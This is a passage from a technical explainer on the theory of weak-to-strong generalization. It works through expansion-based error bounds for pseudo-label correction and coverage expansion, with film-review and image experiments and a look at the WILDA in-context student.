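be the chance that a random neighbour of $x$ gets a different label from $x$. In the strict sense used in the theorem, $f$ is robust at $x$ if this chance is zero. $R(f)$ denotes the inputs at which $f$ is robust, and $\overline{R(f)}$ the rest.

Expansion describes how two sets of inputs connect. Take two sets $A$ and $B$ and two numbers $c$ and $q$. The pair $(A, B)$ satisfies $(c, q)$-expansion if every subset $U$ of $B$ with $P(U \mid B) > q$ also has

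$$P(\mathcal{N}(U) \mid A) > c\, P(U \mid B).$$

Here $B$ is the set of correctly labelled reviews and $A$ the set of wrongly labelled ones. If $c$ is 0.8, the neighbours of any half of the correctly labelled reviews must include more than 40% of the wrongly labelled ones. The number $q$ exempts very small subsets from this condition. In the example with scattered mistakes, any five groups contain half of the correctly labelled reviews and half of the wrongly labelled ones, so $c$ can be arbitrarily close to 1. If all the mistakes are in one group, no correctly labelled review has a wrongly labelled neighbour, so the condition fails for every positive $c$.

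Requiring this of every subset would be too strict. Someone could always pick out the rightly labelled reviews that happen to have no wrongly labelled neighbours. Lang and colleagues need expansion only for subsets that some student could produce. If $\mathcal{F}$ is the class of classifiers available to the student, each $f$ in $\mathcal{F}$ gives one such subset:

$$V_f = \{x \in S_i^{\text{good}} : f(x) = y(x) \text{ and } x \in R(f)\}.$$

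These are the inputs that the teacher and the student both label correctly and at which the student is robust.

### From expansion to a bound on error

With two possible labels, some bookkeeping shows what there is to prove. Let $b$ be the share of $S_i$ on which the student corrects the teacher, and $a$ the share on which the teacher is right and the student wrong. The weak error, which is how often the two disagree, is $a + b$. The student's true error is $a + (\alpha_i - b)$. Putting these together,

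$$\text{err}(f, y \mid S_i) = \text{err}(f, \tilde{y} \mid S_i) + \alpha_i - 2b.$$

Without any information about $b$, we can conclude only that the true error is at most the weak error plus $\alpha_i$. For example, if the teacher is wrong on 11% of inputs and the student disagrees with it on 12%, the student could be wrong on up to 23%.

Expansion gives a lower bound on $b$. Let $v$ be the share of $S_i^{\text{good}}$ that lies in $V_f$. If $v$ exceeds $q$, more than a fraction $cv$ of the wrongly labelled inputs are neighbours of $V_f$. The student is robust on $V_f$, so it gives those neighbours the same label as the members of $V_f$. That label is $i$, which is correct for every input in $S_i$. The student is therefore right on more than a fraction $cv$ of the inputs that the teacher got wrong, and $b$ is at least $c\,\alpha_i v$.

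If $v$ is at least three-quarters, then $2b$ is at least $1.5\,c\,\alpha_i$. Substituting this into the equation above gives most of the theorem, and the remainder is an allowance for inputs at which the student is not robust. In full, Theorem 4.1 has two conditions. The subsets $V_f$ must satisfy $(c, q)$-expansion on $(S_i^{\text{bad}}, S_i^{\text{good}})$ for some $q < \tfrac{3}{4}(1 - 2\alpha_i)$, and the student must satisfy

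$$P\big(f(x) \neq \tilde{y}(x) \text{ or } f \text{ not robust at } x \mid S_i\big) \le \frac{1 - \alpha_i + 3c\,\alpha_i}{4}.$$

Then

$$\text{err}(f, y \mid S_i) \le \frac{2\alpha_i}{1 - 2\alpha_i}\, P\big(\overline{R(f)} \mid S_i\big) + \text{err}(f, \tilde{y} \mid S_i) + \alpha_i\left(1 - \tfrac{3}{2}c\right).$$

The limit on disagreement is derived from a fully robust student that labels exactly three-quarters of the good inputs correctly. This student disagrees with the teacher on the other quarter, which is $(1 - \alpha_i)/4$ of $S_i$, and on the inputs it corrects, which are at least $3c\,\alpha_i/4$ of $S_i$. The limit is the sum of these two fractions, so a student that stays within it must label at least three-quarters of the good inputs correctly. Lang and colleagues chose three-quarters because their trained students met the resulting condition.

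For a fully robust student, the bound falls below the teacher's error rate when the weak error is less than $1.5\,c\,\alpha_i$. High expansion therefore helps, and so does fitting the teacher fairly closely. A student has to disagree with its teacher to improve on it, but robustness and expansion already force it to disagree on many of the teacher's mistakes. Any further disagreement is likely to fall on correct labels.

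The clearest case is co-training, which Blum and Mitchell analysed in 1998. Suppose the teacher sees only a review's title and the student only its body, and that among reviews of the same sentiment the title tells one nothing about the body. Misleading titles then sit above bodies that look like any others. Reviews with the same body count as neighbours, so the student is robust automatically, and $c$ is 1. In this case a tighter form of the bound reduces to

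$$\text{err}(f, y \mid S_i) \le \frac{\text{err}(f, \tilde{y} \mid S_i) - \alpha_i}{1 - 2\alpha_i}.$$

If the titles mislead the teacher 11% of the time, the best possible student disagrees with it on 11% of reviews and makes no errors. Real teachers and students are usually given the same text, so their errors overlap more and $c$ is lower.

### A two-word rule on film reviews

Lang and colleagues tested the theory on IMDb, a dataset of film reviews with 25,000 for training and 25,000 for testing, half of them positive. The teacher was a version of the two-word rule that counts each word and assigns the label of the more frequent one. It gives no label if the counts are equal, which includes every review with neither word. The rule labelled only 6% of reviews. About 4% of the test reviews were negative and received a label, and 2% were positive and received a label. The rule was wrong on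 11% of these negative reviews and 33% of these positive ones, perhaps because a favourable review may well describe a villain or a crime as "horrible".

The student was a linear classifier on top of SentenceBERT, a pretrained model that turns a text into a list of numbers (an embedding) and places texts with similar meanings close together. Training adjusted only the classifier's weights. Lang and colleagues trained the classifier five times, each time on a random 80% of the labelled training reviews, and decided when to stop by checking its agreement with the rule's labels on the other 20%. Many researchers use correct labels for this step, which raises the student's score considerably but gives it information the teacher could not supply.

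To measure expansion, they needed neighbours that the rule would label differently. For example, the rule labels a negative review containing "an incredible burden" as positive. A paraphrase model rewrote such reviews without "incredible" or "horrible", and GPT-4 then rewrote the result to include the opposite word, giving "a horrible burden", which the rule labels correctly. A classifier trained on correct labels screened out rewrites whose sentiment seemed to have changed. The expansion $c$ is the share of wrongly labelled reviews whose rewrite falls among the reviews the student gets right, divided by the share of rightly labelled reviews that the student gets right. They took the lowest ratio from the five training runs.

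| | Negative reviews (label 0) | Positive reviews (label 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher's error rate, $\alpha$ | 0.11 | 0.33 |
| Expansion, $c$ | 0.848 | 0.497 |
| Student's weak error | 0.12 | 0.29 |
| Bound from Theorem 4.1 | 0.09 | 0.37 |
| Tighter bound | 0.05 | 0.37 |
| Student's true error | 0.04 | 0.35 |

(The weak and true errors are the worst of the five runs. Both bounds take the student to be fully robust.)

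For negative reviews, Theorem 4.1 gives $0.12 + 0.11(1 - 1.5 \times 0.848)$, or about 0.09. For positive reviews it gives $0.29 + 0.33(1 - 1.5 \times 0.497)$, or about 0.37. The values that Lang and colleagues report, 0.05 and 0.37, come from a version that skips the simplification to three-quarters. With $c' = c/(1 - \alpha_i + c\,\alpha_i)$ and a fully robust student, it is

$$\text{err}(f, y \mid S_i) \le \frac{\text{err}(f, \tilde{y} \mid S_i) - \alpha_i(2c' - 1)}{1 - 2c'\alpha_i}.$$

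On negative reviews, both bounds are below the teacher's error rate, and the student corrected the teacher, cutting the error from 0.11 to 0.04. The student averaged 95.5% accuracy against the rule's 89.5%, with a standard deviation of 1.4 points. On positive reviews, the bounds are above the teacher's error rate. The student averaged 69.1% against the rule's 67.1%, but with a standard deviation of 4.6 points, so the two were about equally accurate. In its worst run, the student was slightly less accurate than the rule.

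The earlier bookkeeping can be applied to both cases if we assume that the worst weak error and the worst true error came from the same run. Out of every 100 covered negative reviews, the rule mislabelled 11. The student corrected about 9.5 of these but mislabelled about 2.5 reviews that the rule had got right. Out of every 100 covered positive reviews, the rule mislabelled 33. The student corrected about 13.5 of these but mislabelled about 15.5 that the rule had got right, so it made slightly more errors than the rule did.

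*Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Charikar, 2024) measures the student's gain by its misfit, which is how far it departs from the teacher's labels. The result applies to regression, where models predict numbers instead of classes. In classification, the gain equals the weak error only if every disagreement is a correction. On negative reviews, the gain was 7 points with a weak error of 12. On positive reviews, there was no gain even though the weak error was 29 points, so the amount of disagreement is a poor guide to the gain unless one also knows which examples the student and teacher disagree on.

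The main gap in the test is that Lang and colleagues left the share of non-robust inputs out of their bounds, because they wanted to show that expansion was present. On negative reviews, the bound from Theorem 4.1 stays below the teacher's 0.11 only if the student is non-robust on less than about 7% of inputs. The tighter bound allows about 26%. Under the strict definition, a single paraphrase that the student labels differently makes an input non-robust, so a real student could easily exceed either limit. Lang and colleagues also prove a version for students that give the same label to most of an input's neighbours instead of all of them, which is a more realistic requirement.

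The measured expansion is also uncertain. The theorem requires the lowest value over every classifier the student might become, but the experiment took the lowest of five. Lang and colleagues prove that the measured value is unlikely to be far above the true one if the sample is large compared with the complexity of the student's class. However, a linear classifier on this embedding has 768 weights, and the test set contains only about a hundred negative reviews that the rule got wrong, so the guarantee is too loose to be useful here. Measuring expansion also requires correct labels, as calculating the PGR does, so it can help explain a result but cannot predict one where the answers are unknown.

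### Students that can copy the teacher

Lang and colleagues also trained a bag-of-words classifier on the same pseudo-labels. It gives each word a weight and adds up the weights of the words in a review. It can reproduce the rule exactly by giving "incredible" a large positive weight, "horrible" a large negative weight and every other word zero. On the covered reviews, it matched the rule's accuracy of 89.5% for negative reviews and 67.1% for positive ones.

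The bag-of-words model could learn sentiment well. Trained on correct labels, it reached 84.9% on the whole test set, not far below the SentenceBERT student's 89.4%. It gained nothing from the rule because it could easily reproduce the rule's mistakes. The SentenceBERT student's embedding makes those mistakes much harder to reproduce. It places "an incredible burden" and "a horrible burden" close together because they mean nearly the same thing, so a linear classifier will usually give them the same label.

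The theorem cannot apply to an exact copy of the teacher on negative reviews, where the copy has a weak error of 0 and a true error of 0.11. If the copy were fully robust and $c$ were 0.848, the theorem would limit its true error to $0.11(1 - 1.272)$, or about −0.03, which is impossible. The copy never disagrees with the teacher, so the condition it breaks must be robustness. That condition allows a student to be non-robust on up to 29% of inputs, but even at 29% the bound would be only about 0.05, still below the copy's actual error. The copy must therefore be non-robust on more than 29% of the covered negative reviews, as we would expect of a classifier that changes its answer whenever "horrible" becomes "incredible".

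The same conflict can show up as a failure of expansion. Lang and colleagues prove that the expansion condition fails if the student's hypothesis class contains an exact copy of the teacher. The correctly labelled reviews at which the copy is robust cannot have wrongly labelled neighbours from the same true class, because the copy would give those neighbours a different label. This violates expansion if the set of such reviews is larger than $q$. If the set is smaller, the copy is non-robust on too many inputs to meet the theorem's other condition. A single copy in the hypothesis class therefore removes the guarantee for every other student in it, including those that would have done well.

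A more flexible class of students can therefore tighten the bound by lowering the weak error, but it also loosens the bound by making the teacher's mistakes easier to fit, which lowers $c$. Lang and colleagues note that this agrees with benchmark results in which the more flexible student is better on some problems and the more restricted one on others.

Read literally, the theorem gives no guarantee for large language models. A model with billions of trainable weights can fit almost any labelling of a few thousand reviews, so the classifiers it can represent include a copy of nearly any teacher. The IMDb experiment suggests a way round this problem: count only the classifiers that training actually produces. Lang and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Stanton and colleagues, which found that students often fail to match their teachers exactly even when they have the capacity to, possibly because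 of how they are optimised. On this view, how long a student is trained and which of its weights are trained can determine whether it corrects its teacher.

Regularisation, which penalises large weights, can also keep a student from copying its teacher. Lang and colleagues mention that it might have stopped the bag-of-words model from relying on two words. Moniri and Hassani (2025) prove in *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* that it can be enough by itself in ridge regression, which is linear regression with such a penalty. A teacher whose penalty is too small fits some of the noise in its training data. A student with a better-chosen penalty can compensate and have a lower error than the teacher on new data, even though it learns only from the teacher's labels.

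## From local corrections to wider coverage

The two-word rule leaves 94% of the film reviews unlabelled, so a student trained on its labels gets none for those reviews. Lang and colleagues' SentenceBERT student still averaged 85.8% accuracy on the unlabelled negative reviews and 74.9% on the unlabelled positive ones. The bag-of-words student classified all the unlabelled reviews as negative, so it scored 100% on the negative ones and 0% on the positive ones. The usual explanation for the SentenceBERT student's success extends the argument about paraphrases from mislabelled reviews to unlabelled ones.

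### Labels and links

In the graph below, each letter stands for a negative review, and a line joins two reviews that paraphrase each other. The teacher labelled A, B and C correctly and D wrongly. It did not label the six reviews with a question mark.

```
A(neg) --- B(neg) --- C(neg)            H(?) --- I(?)
  |          |          |                  \     /
D(pos) --- E(?) ----- F(?) --- G(?)          J(?)
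```

Suppose the student always gives linked reviews the same label. Reviews A to G must then share one label, because a path of links connects them all. The student disagrees with the teacher once, on D, if that label is negative, and three times if it is positive. Training therefore favours negative, which corrects D and also gives the right answer for E, F and G, although G is two links away from the nearest labelled review. In this local-to-global argument, enough links extend the local requirement that neighbours agree to a whole region, and the student gives every review there the teacher's more common label.

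The argument fails for H, I and J. The student must give all three the same label, but no link joins them to a labelled review, so it fits the teacher equally well whether it calls them negative or positive. If the teacher had labelled H incorrectly, the requirement that linked reviews share a label would have spread the mistake to I and J. The argument also requires every link to join reviews of the same class. If a positive review were a neighbour of G, the student would have to call it negative too, along with everything linked to it.

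### Self-training with consistent answers

Wei, Shen and colleagues (2020) turned this argument into a theorem in *Theoretical Analysis of Self-Training with Deep Networks on Unlabeled Data*. Their main examples are images, where two images are neighbours if small changes to each, such as a crop or a slight shift in pixel values, can produce the same image.

Their expansion assumption applies within a single class. Let $P_i(V)$ be the share of class $i$ that lies in a set $V$. The class satisfies $(a, c)$-expansion if every $V$ with $P_i(V) \le a$ has

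$$P_i(\mathcal{N}(V)) \ge \min\{c\,P_i(V),\ 1\}.$$

With $c = 4$, for example, any set containing 5% of the class has a neighbourhood containing at least 20% of the class. This $c$ is a growth factor greater than 1, so it is not comparable with Lang and colleagues' $c$, which relates shares of two different sets.

The consistency requirement is part of the training. Let $R(G)$ be the share of inputs for which some permitted small change alters the answer of classifier $G$, and let $L(G, \tilde{y})$ be the share on which $G$ disagrees with the teacher. The student minimises a weighted sum of the two:

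$$\frac{c+1}{c-1}\,L(G, \tilde{y}) + \frac{2c}{c-1}\,R(G).$$

The theorem assumes that the teacher is wrong on less than a third of every class, and that sets up to the size of its mistakes expand by a factor of more than 3. In the bound, $c$ is the smaller of this factor and $1/\bar{a}$, where $\bar{a}$ is the teacher's error rate on its worst class. If $\mu$ limits the share of inputs that a small change could move into another true class, then

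$$\text{err}(G, y) \le \frac{2}{c-1}\,\text{err}(\tilde{y}, y) + \frac{2c}{c-1}\,\mu.$$

For a teacher that is wrong on 10% of every class, with $c = 6$ and $\mu = 0.5\%$, the student's error is at most 4% plus 1.2%, or 5.2%. With $c = 3$, the first term alone would equal the teacher's error, so the theorem can guarantee an improvement only when $c$ is greater than 3.

The 4% comes from counting disagreements. Suppose a perfectly consistent student disagrees with this teacher on 10% of inputs, and both are wrong on 3%. The neighbourhood of that 3% holds at least 18% of inputs, and the student is wrong on all of it. At most 10% can be the teacher's mistakes, so the student is wrong on at least 8% that the teacher labelled correctly. It also disagrees with the teacher on the 7% it corrected, which makes at least 15%, not the assumed 10%. The same calculation limits the shared mistakes to 2%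 of inputs. The student can then make its own mistakes on at most another 2%, for a total of 4%.

Wei and colleagues also prove a version without a teacher. It assumes that every set of up to half a class expands by a factor $c > 1$. A classifier that uses each label often enough while being as consistent as possible then has error at most $\max\{c/(c-1),\,2\}\,\mu$, once its labels are matched to the true classes. In this version, the links group the inputs into classes, and labels are needed only to name the classes.

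Some of the experiments test the consistency requirement separately. In one, a classifier trained on MNIST, a set of plain handwritten digits, labelled digits on coloured backgrounds with 57.3% accuracy. A student trained only to fit those labels reached 60.7%, and adding a penalty for changing its answer under small, deliberately chosen alterations to the image raised this to 79.8%. On a pair of photograph datasets, the same penalty raised accuracy only from 62.0% to 62.3%. These are single runs, and each score is the student's best during training, so the second difference could easily be chance.

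In another experiment, Wei and colleagues searched for neighbours directly. They used an image generator to produce pictures of ten kinds of thing, including dogs and boats, and trained a classifier that got 93.7% of them right. For each of 200 new images of each kind, they then looked for a very similar image that the classifier got wrong, and found one for 20% of the new images. The neighbourhood of the classifier's mistakes therefore covered about 20% of all images, 3.2 times the roughly 6.3% that were mistakes. This is only just above the factor of 3 that the theorem requires, which must also hold for every subset of the mistakes.

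Self-training with the consistency penalty then raised the classifier's accuracy to 95.7%. Excluding images almost identical to their starting image, it corrected about two-thirds of the mislabelled images the search had found. The closer a mislabelled image was to its starting image, the more often the student corrected it. None of these images were in the self-training data, so the student had not memorised the corrections. This is fairly direct evidence for the local part of the argument.

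### Why the bound needs two-thirds coverage

Wei and colleagues assume the teacher labels every input. To apply their theorem to a teacher that sometimes abstains, Lang and colleagues count each missing label as a mistake, since "no label" is never the correct label. The theorem allows mistakes on less than a third of each class, so the teacher must label more than two-thirds of each class.

Wrong labels count toward the same limit as missing ones. If a teacher labels 80% of a class and gets a tenth of those labels wrong, 20% are missing and 8% are wrong, and the total of 28% is within the limit. At 70% coverage with the same error rate, the total is 37% and the theorem no longer applies. The two-word rule has only 6% coverage, so its missing labels alone far exceed the limit.

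Even on reviews that the rule labels, the theorem's requirement can fail. In Lang and colleagues' terms, the theorem requires the student's mistakes on wrongly labelled reviews to expand to rightly labelled ones with $c$ above $\alpha_i/(1-\alpha_i)$. Lang and colleagues measured 0.17 for negative reviews, which is above the threshold of 0.12, but 0.32 for positive reviews, which is below the threshold of 0.49. Wei and colleagues' training objective also contains $c$, so using it would require knowing the expansion before training the student.

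### A bound for inputs without labels

Lang and colleagues' Theorem 4.2 treats the unlabelled inputs separately and sets no minimum coverage. Let $T_i$ be the uncovered inputs whose correct label is $i$. The theorem has three conditions:

- The sets of uncovered inputs on which a student could be wrong and robust satisfy $(c, q)$-expansion to the rightly labelled inputs, that is, on $(S_i^{\text{good}}, T_i)$.
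- The sets on which a student could be right and robust satisfy $(c, q)$-expansion to the wrongly labelled inputs, that is, on $(S_i^{\text{bad}}, T_i)$.
- The student fits the teacher well enough and is robust enough that $\text{err}(f, \tilde{y} \mid S_i) + P(\overline{R(f)} \mid T_i) < c(1 - q - \alpha_i)$.

Then

$$\text{err}(f, y \mid T_i) \le \left(1 + \frac{\alpha_i}{1 - 2\alpha_i}\right) P\big(\overline{R(f)} \mid T_i\big) + \max\left(q,\ \frac{\text{err}(f, \tilde{y} \mid S_i) - c\,\alpha_i}{c\,(1 - 2\alpha_i)}\right).$$

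The last fraction has a short derivation. Suppose the student is fully robust and is wrong on a share $u$ of the uncovered inputs. By the first condition, the neighbours of these mistakes include at least a share $cu$ of the rightly labelled inputs. The student is wrong on those too, so it disagrees with the teacher there. By the second condition, the neighbours of its right answers include at least a share $c(1-u)$ of the wrongly labelled inputs. The student is right on those, which again means disagreeing with the teacher. Altogether,

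$$\text{err}(f, \tilde{y} \mid S_i) \ge (1 - \alpha_i)\,c\,u + \alpha_i\,c\,(1 - u) = c\,\alpha_i + c\,(1 - 2\alpha_i)\,u,$$

and solving for $u$ gives the fraction. A student that is right about every unlabelled input must therefore disagree with the teacher on at least $c\,\alpha_i$ of the labelled ones. Only disagreement beyond that leaves room for mistakes. The third condition rules out a student that is wrong about nearly all the unlabelled inputs, because such a student would disagree with the teacher far more often.

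As an example, take a teacher that is wrong on 10% of the inputs it labels and a student that disagrees with it on 15% of them. Let $c$ be 0.8, let the student be non-robust on 2% of the uncovered inputs, and let $q$ be small. The third condition holds, since 0.17 is well below 0.72. The bound is

$$1.125 \times 0.02 + \frac{0.15 - 0.08}{0.8 \times 0.8} \approx 0.02 + 0.11 = 0.13.$$

With $c$ at 0.5, the bound would be about 0.27. Lang and colleagues also prove a version without the second condition, in which the fraction becomes $\text{err}(f, \tilde{y} \mid S_i)/(c(1-\alpha_i))$. With the original numbers, that version gives about 0.23. Knowing that the unlabelled inputs are linked to the teacher's mistakes as well as to its correct labels therefore gives a better bound, because the student's disagreement with the teacher on those mistakes no longer counts against the student.

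The cut-off cluster affects the theorem's bound through $q$. In the graph, a consistent student could be wrong on all of H, I and J, which are half of the unlabelled reviews and have no labelled neighbours. Expansion then fails for every positive $c$ unless $q$ is at least one half, and the bound can never be lower than $q$. If the cluster held only 5% of the unlabelled reviews and the rest had good links, $q$ could be 0.05 and the bound could still be useful. G is not a problem, because a consistent student that is wrong about G must also be wrong about F, which has a labelled neighbour. The theorem therefore does not require expansion to hold for G alone.

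A teacher that labels only the cases it is sure about can make the links worse. *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (2025) notes that a stricter filter shrinks the covered set and enlarges the uncovered one, and that the two sets may stop resembling each other. The remaining labels may be more accurate, but if they all belong to easy inputs, the hard inputs could become like H, I and J.

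### Film reviews with neither word

Lang and colleagues measured both kinds of expansion for the two-word rule. They used a version of the theorem with a separate rate for each, $c_1$ for links from mistakes to rightly labelled reviews and $c_2$ for links from right answers to wrongly labelled ones. For a fully robust student and a small $q$, the bound is

$$\frac{\text{err}(f, \tilde{y} \mid S_i) - c_2\,\alpha_i}{c_1 - (c_1 + c_2)\,\alpha_i}.$$

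| | Negative reviews (label 0) | Positive reviews (label 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Expansion to rightly labelled reviews, $c_1$ | 0.16 | 0.75 |
| Expansion to wrongly labelled reviews, $c_2$ | 0.98 | 0.55 |
| Weak error on covered reviews | 0.12 | 0.29 |
| Bound on uncovered reviews | 0.37 | 0.33 |
| Worst observed error on uncovered reviews | 0.16 | 0.29 |

(The expansion values are the lowest and the errors the highest of five training runs.)

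The positive reviews fit the theory well. The bound of 0.33 is below the 0.5 expected from guessing and not far above the worst student's error of 0.29. The simpler version of the theorem, which ignores links to the teacher's mistakes, would give a bound of about 0.58, too high to guarantee better results than guessing. Lang and colleagues left the non-robust share out of this bound, as they did with their others. Based on their proof, each percentage point of non-robust reviews would add about 1.6 points to the bound, so it would stay below 0.5 up to a share of roughly 11%.

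For negative reviews, the bound is much more fragile. If $c_1$ were 0.14 instead of 0.16, the bound would be about 0.73. The theorem's third condition also fails if the student is non-robust on more than about 2% of the uncovered reviews. The student still did well, with a worst error of 0.16. The low $c_1$ means its mistakes on unlabelled reviews were seldom paraphrases of reviews the rule had labelled correctly. One would expect this if most of the mistakes lay in regions with few links to good labels.

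Pseudo-label correction and coverage expansion do not always occur together. On positive reviews that the rule labelled, the student did not consistently improve on the rule. It averaged 69.1% accuracy against the rule's 67.1%, a difference smaller than the variation between training runs. The student was more accurate on positive reviews that the rule did not label, averaging 74.9%, perhaps because a favourable review that contains the word "horrible" is unusually hard to classify. Coverage expansion also has a lower standard to meet, since the teacher gives no answers on unlabelled inputs and the student only has to beat a guess, whereas correction requires beating the teacher. Overall, the student scored 81.8% on the test set, compared with 89.4% for the same kind of classifier trained on correct labels.

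### Agreement with most neighbours

The strict definition of robustness is too demanding for real classifiers, because a student fails it if even one paraphrase gets a different label. Under Lang and colleagues' relaxed definition, a classifier is $\eta$-robust at $x$ if at most a share $\eta$ of $x$'s neighbours get a different label from $x$. Setting $\eta = 0$ gives the strict definition.

The relaxed definition is much easier to satisfy. If the student gives a random input and a random neighbour different labels with probability $\gamma$, then it fails to be $\eta$-robust on at most a fraction $\gamma/\eta$ of inputs. For example, if neighbours disagree 1% of the time and $\eta$ is 0.2, the student is $\eta$-robust on at least 95% of inputs.

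The relaxation creates a problem for expansion. A set may reach many inputs only through rare links, and those may be exactly the links on which the student changes its answer. Lang and colleagues deal with this by giving every link a weight, the product of the probabilities of the two inputs it joins. The $\eta$-robust neighbourhood size of a set $U$ is the smallest share of the target set that still accounts for at least $1 - \eta$ of the link weight attached to $U$:

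$$P_{1-\eta}(U, A) = \min_V \big\{P(V \mid A) : w(V, U) \ge (1-\eta)\,w(\mathcal{N}(U), U)\big\}.$$

Suppose a set of reviews has links to a hundred equally common mislabelled reviews, and ten of these carry 95% of the weight because they paraphrase many reviews in the set. Ordinary expansion counts all hundred, while robust expansion with $\eta = 0.05$ counts only the ten. Robust expansion requires this smaller neighbourhood to exceed $c\,P(U \mid B)$. With that change, both theorems hold for students that agree with most of their neighbours.

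A larger $\eta$ lets more inputs count as robust, but it allows more links to drop out, which can lower $c$. The film-review experiment measured ordinary expansion, so it does not show whether the version that suits real students holds on that data.

### Estimating expansion from data

For a given student, expansion is a ratio of two shares. Among the unlabelled positive reviews, let $U$ be the ones the student gets wrong. The denominator is the share of unlabelled positive reviews that lie in $U$, which anyone with the correct labels can count. The numerator is the share of correctly labelled positive reviews that have a neighbour in $U$. Counting that directly would require pairs of paraphrases in the data, and a sample of a few thousand reviews may contain none.

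Lang and colleagues solve this by giving each labelled review one neighbour. The paraphrase model rewrites the review without "horrible" or "incredible", so the rule would leave the rewrite unlabelled. If the student is wrong about the rewrites of 15% of the correctly labelled reviews and wrong about 20% of the unlabelled reviews, the ratio is 0.75. The true ratio may be higher, because a review could have other neighbours in $U$ that the model did not produce.

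The theorem requires the lowest such ratio over all the students that training could have produced, which is hard to find. Three hundred inputs have more than $10^{90}$ subsets, and checking every subset of a graph for expansion is coNP-complete, so no efficient method is known for the general problem. Lang and colleagues only need the subsets that some student could generate, but they left open whether anyone can search those efficiently. They approximated the search by taking the lowest ratio from their five training runs.

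Using only one rewrite per review can make the estimate of $c$ too low, and trying only five students can make it too high. A bound computed from this estimate is therefore not guaranteed to hold, but it can still be a reasonable guide to where a student will do well.

The bound was looser in one application outside text. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Enables Fully Automated De Novo Training of Multi-head Mask-RCNN Model* (2025) applied Lang and colleagues' formula to a model that outlines cell nuclei in images of brain tissue. The bound for pseudo-label correction was 0.32, and the observed error was 0.17. The student improved on its teacher, but the bound was nearly twice the observed error, so it gave only a rough estimate of the student's accuracy.

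### Finished classifiers and training

The theorems concern a finished classifier. Their bounds depend on how often it agrees with the teacher, how consistent it is and how the inputs connect, but not on the order in which it learned its answers. Two students with the same final answers get the same bound, even if one learned the labelled reviews first and the other was right about the unlabelled ones from the first step.

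Descriptions of the theory often suggest that corrections spread gradually. Wei and colleagues write that correctly labelled neighbours "gradually" clean up the wrong labels, although their theorem is about whichever classifier minimises the training objective. Jukić and Šnajder attribute WILDA's gains to local consistency that refines noisy labels and to generalisation beyond the teacher's scope. Jukić's doctoral thesis, *Improving Data and Parameter Efficiency of Neural Language Models Using Representation Analysis*, describes the corrections as progressively expanding coverage. Corrections may spread this way, but the evidence would have to come from training itself. If they do, inputs close to correctly labelled ones should be classified correctly in the early epochs and more distant inputs later.

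Corrections can spread in self-training over several rounds, because the answers a student corrects in one round can become labels in the next. In WILDA, the teacher runs with the adapter off, so the student's corrections never enter the labels. Any spreading would have to happen inside the adapter. All inputs share the adapter's weights, so a single update can change the answers to near and distant inputs together.

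Researchers have followed the training process in much simpler networks. Oh, Song and Yun (2025), in *From Linear to Nonlinear*, analysed a small two-layer image network that learns from a linear teacher. When data are plentiful, the student corrects the teacher's labels early in training, but training too long can then make it worse. Oliveira and Paquette (2026), in *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, studied networks with a fixed random first layer, where the student is stronger because its first layer is wider than the teacher's. In the best case they found, the student's error scales as the square of the teacher's, so cutting the teacher's error to a tenth cuts the student's to about a hundredth. With other stopping times or harder targets, the improvement can be smaller or disappear. The static bounds depend on the stopping time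 only through its effect on the finished student's weak error and robustness.

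## Testing the explanation on the in-context student

The theory explains WILDA's gains only if the student gives similar inputs the same answer and its teacher's mistakes lie near correctly labelled inputs. Jukić and Šnajder looked for signs of this in the shuffled student built on Llama 3, pooling examples from the seven GLUE tasks. They also tested students on tasks the students had not trained on. The results fit the theory, but most also fit other explanations.

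### Sensitivity to small changes

One measurement concerned how far a small change to the input moves the network's internal output. The Lipschitz constant of a function $f$ is the smallest $L$ for which

$$\|f(x) - f(x')\| \le L\,\|x - x'\|$$

holds for every pair of inputs. Computing it exactly for a large language model is intractable, so Jukić and Šnajder used the Jacobian $J(x)$, the matrix of rates at which each output number changes with each input number. The inputs were the token embeddings and the outputs came from the network's penultimate layer. The Jacobian's spectral norm $\|J(x)\|_2$ is the fastest rate of change in any direction at $x$, and it never exceeds $L$. The Frobenius norm $\|J(x)\|_F$, the square root of the sum of the squared entries, is easier to compute. If $r$ is the rank of the matrix, the two are related by

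$$\|J(x)\|_2 \le \|J(x)\|_F \le \sqrt{r}\,\|J(x)\|_2.$$

The student's Frobenius norms were clearly lower than those of the prompted model and the model trained by pattern-based fine-tuning. This suggests that the student's internal output is less sensitive to small changes, which is consistent with the theory.

However, the norm does not bound the robustness that the theorems require. The Frobenius norm at a point and $L$ are both at least as large as the spectral norm there, so either can be larger than the other. With a rank of 100 and a Frobenius norm of 10, the spectral norm, which is the fastest rate of change at that point, can be anywhere from 1 to 10. Jukić and Šnajder call the norm a proxy and cite evidence that the Lipschitz constant tends to follow the spectral norm closely.

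Even the exact Lipschitz constant would not fully determine robustness in Lang and colleagues' sense, which is whether a paraphrase gets the same label. A paraphrase can be far from the original in embedding space, and whether the label changes also depends on how close the original was to the boundary between labels. In addition, halving the numbers in a network's penultimate layer and doubling the weights applied to them would halve the norm without changing any answers. A more direct test would be to paraphrase the test inputs and count how often each model changes its answer.

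The comparison with the prompted model has another problem if that model's Jacobian includes the embeddings of the sixteen demonstrations, because the many extra entries would tend to raise its Frobenius norm. The comparison with pattern-based fine-tuning is probably fairer, but a low norm there could have several causes. For example, training a student to predict "80% negative" encourages less sharp distinctions than training it to predict "100% negative".

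### Corrections during training

Jukić and Šnajder also tracked the share of the teacher's wrong labels that the student corrected on its training inputs. This share rose over the ten epochs on the GLUE tasks. It levelled off sooner on SST and QNLI. They attribute this to the less varied language of those two tasks.

The WILDA student's corrections became more common as training went on, which is better evidence than the norms. A student that was only learning to copy would disagree with its teacher less over time. On a task with two labels, every disagreement with a wrong label is a correction, so that student's corrections would become rarer.

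The rise does not show why the student makes these corrections. By the tenth epoch, the shuffled student has learned from ten orders, so mistakes caused by a single bad order could have averaged out. The curve would then rise even if similar inputs had no influence on one another. Plotting the same curve for the fixed student would help separate these two explanations, because its teacher gives the same answers throughout.

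The counts are also small for some tasks. The prompted teacher is right on 93.5% of SST reviews, so a hundred training inputs would typically contain only six or seven wrong labels, and one extra correction would raise the correction rate by about 15 percentage points. The curve also leaves out the training inputs that the student got wrong and the teacher got right. These mistakes can cancel out the corrections, as they did with the two-word rule on positive reviews. WILDA's test scores do show a net gain, so the corrections must outnumber the new mistakes on the test inputs.

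### Corrections and distance

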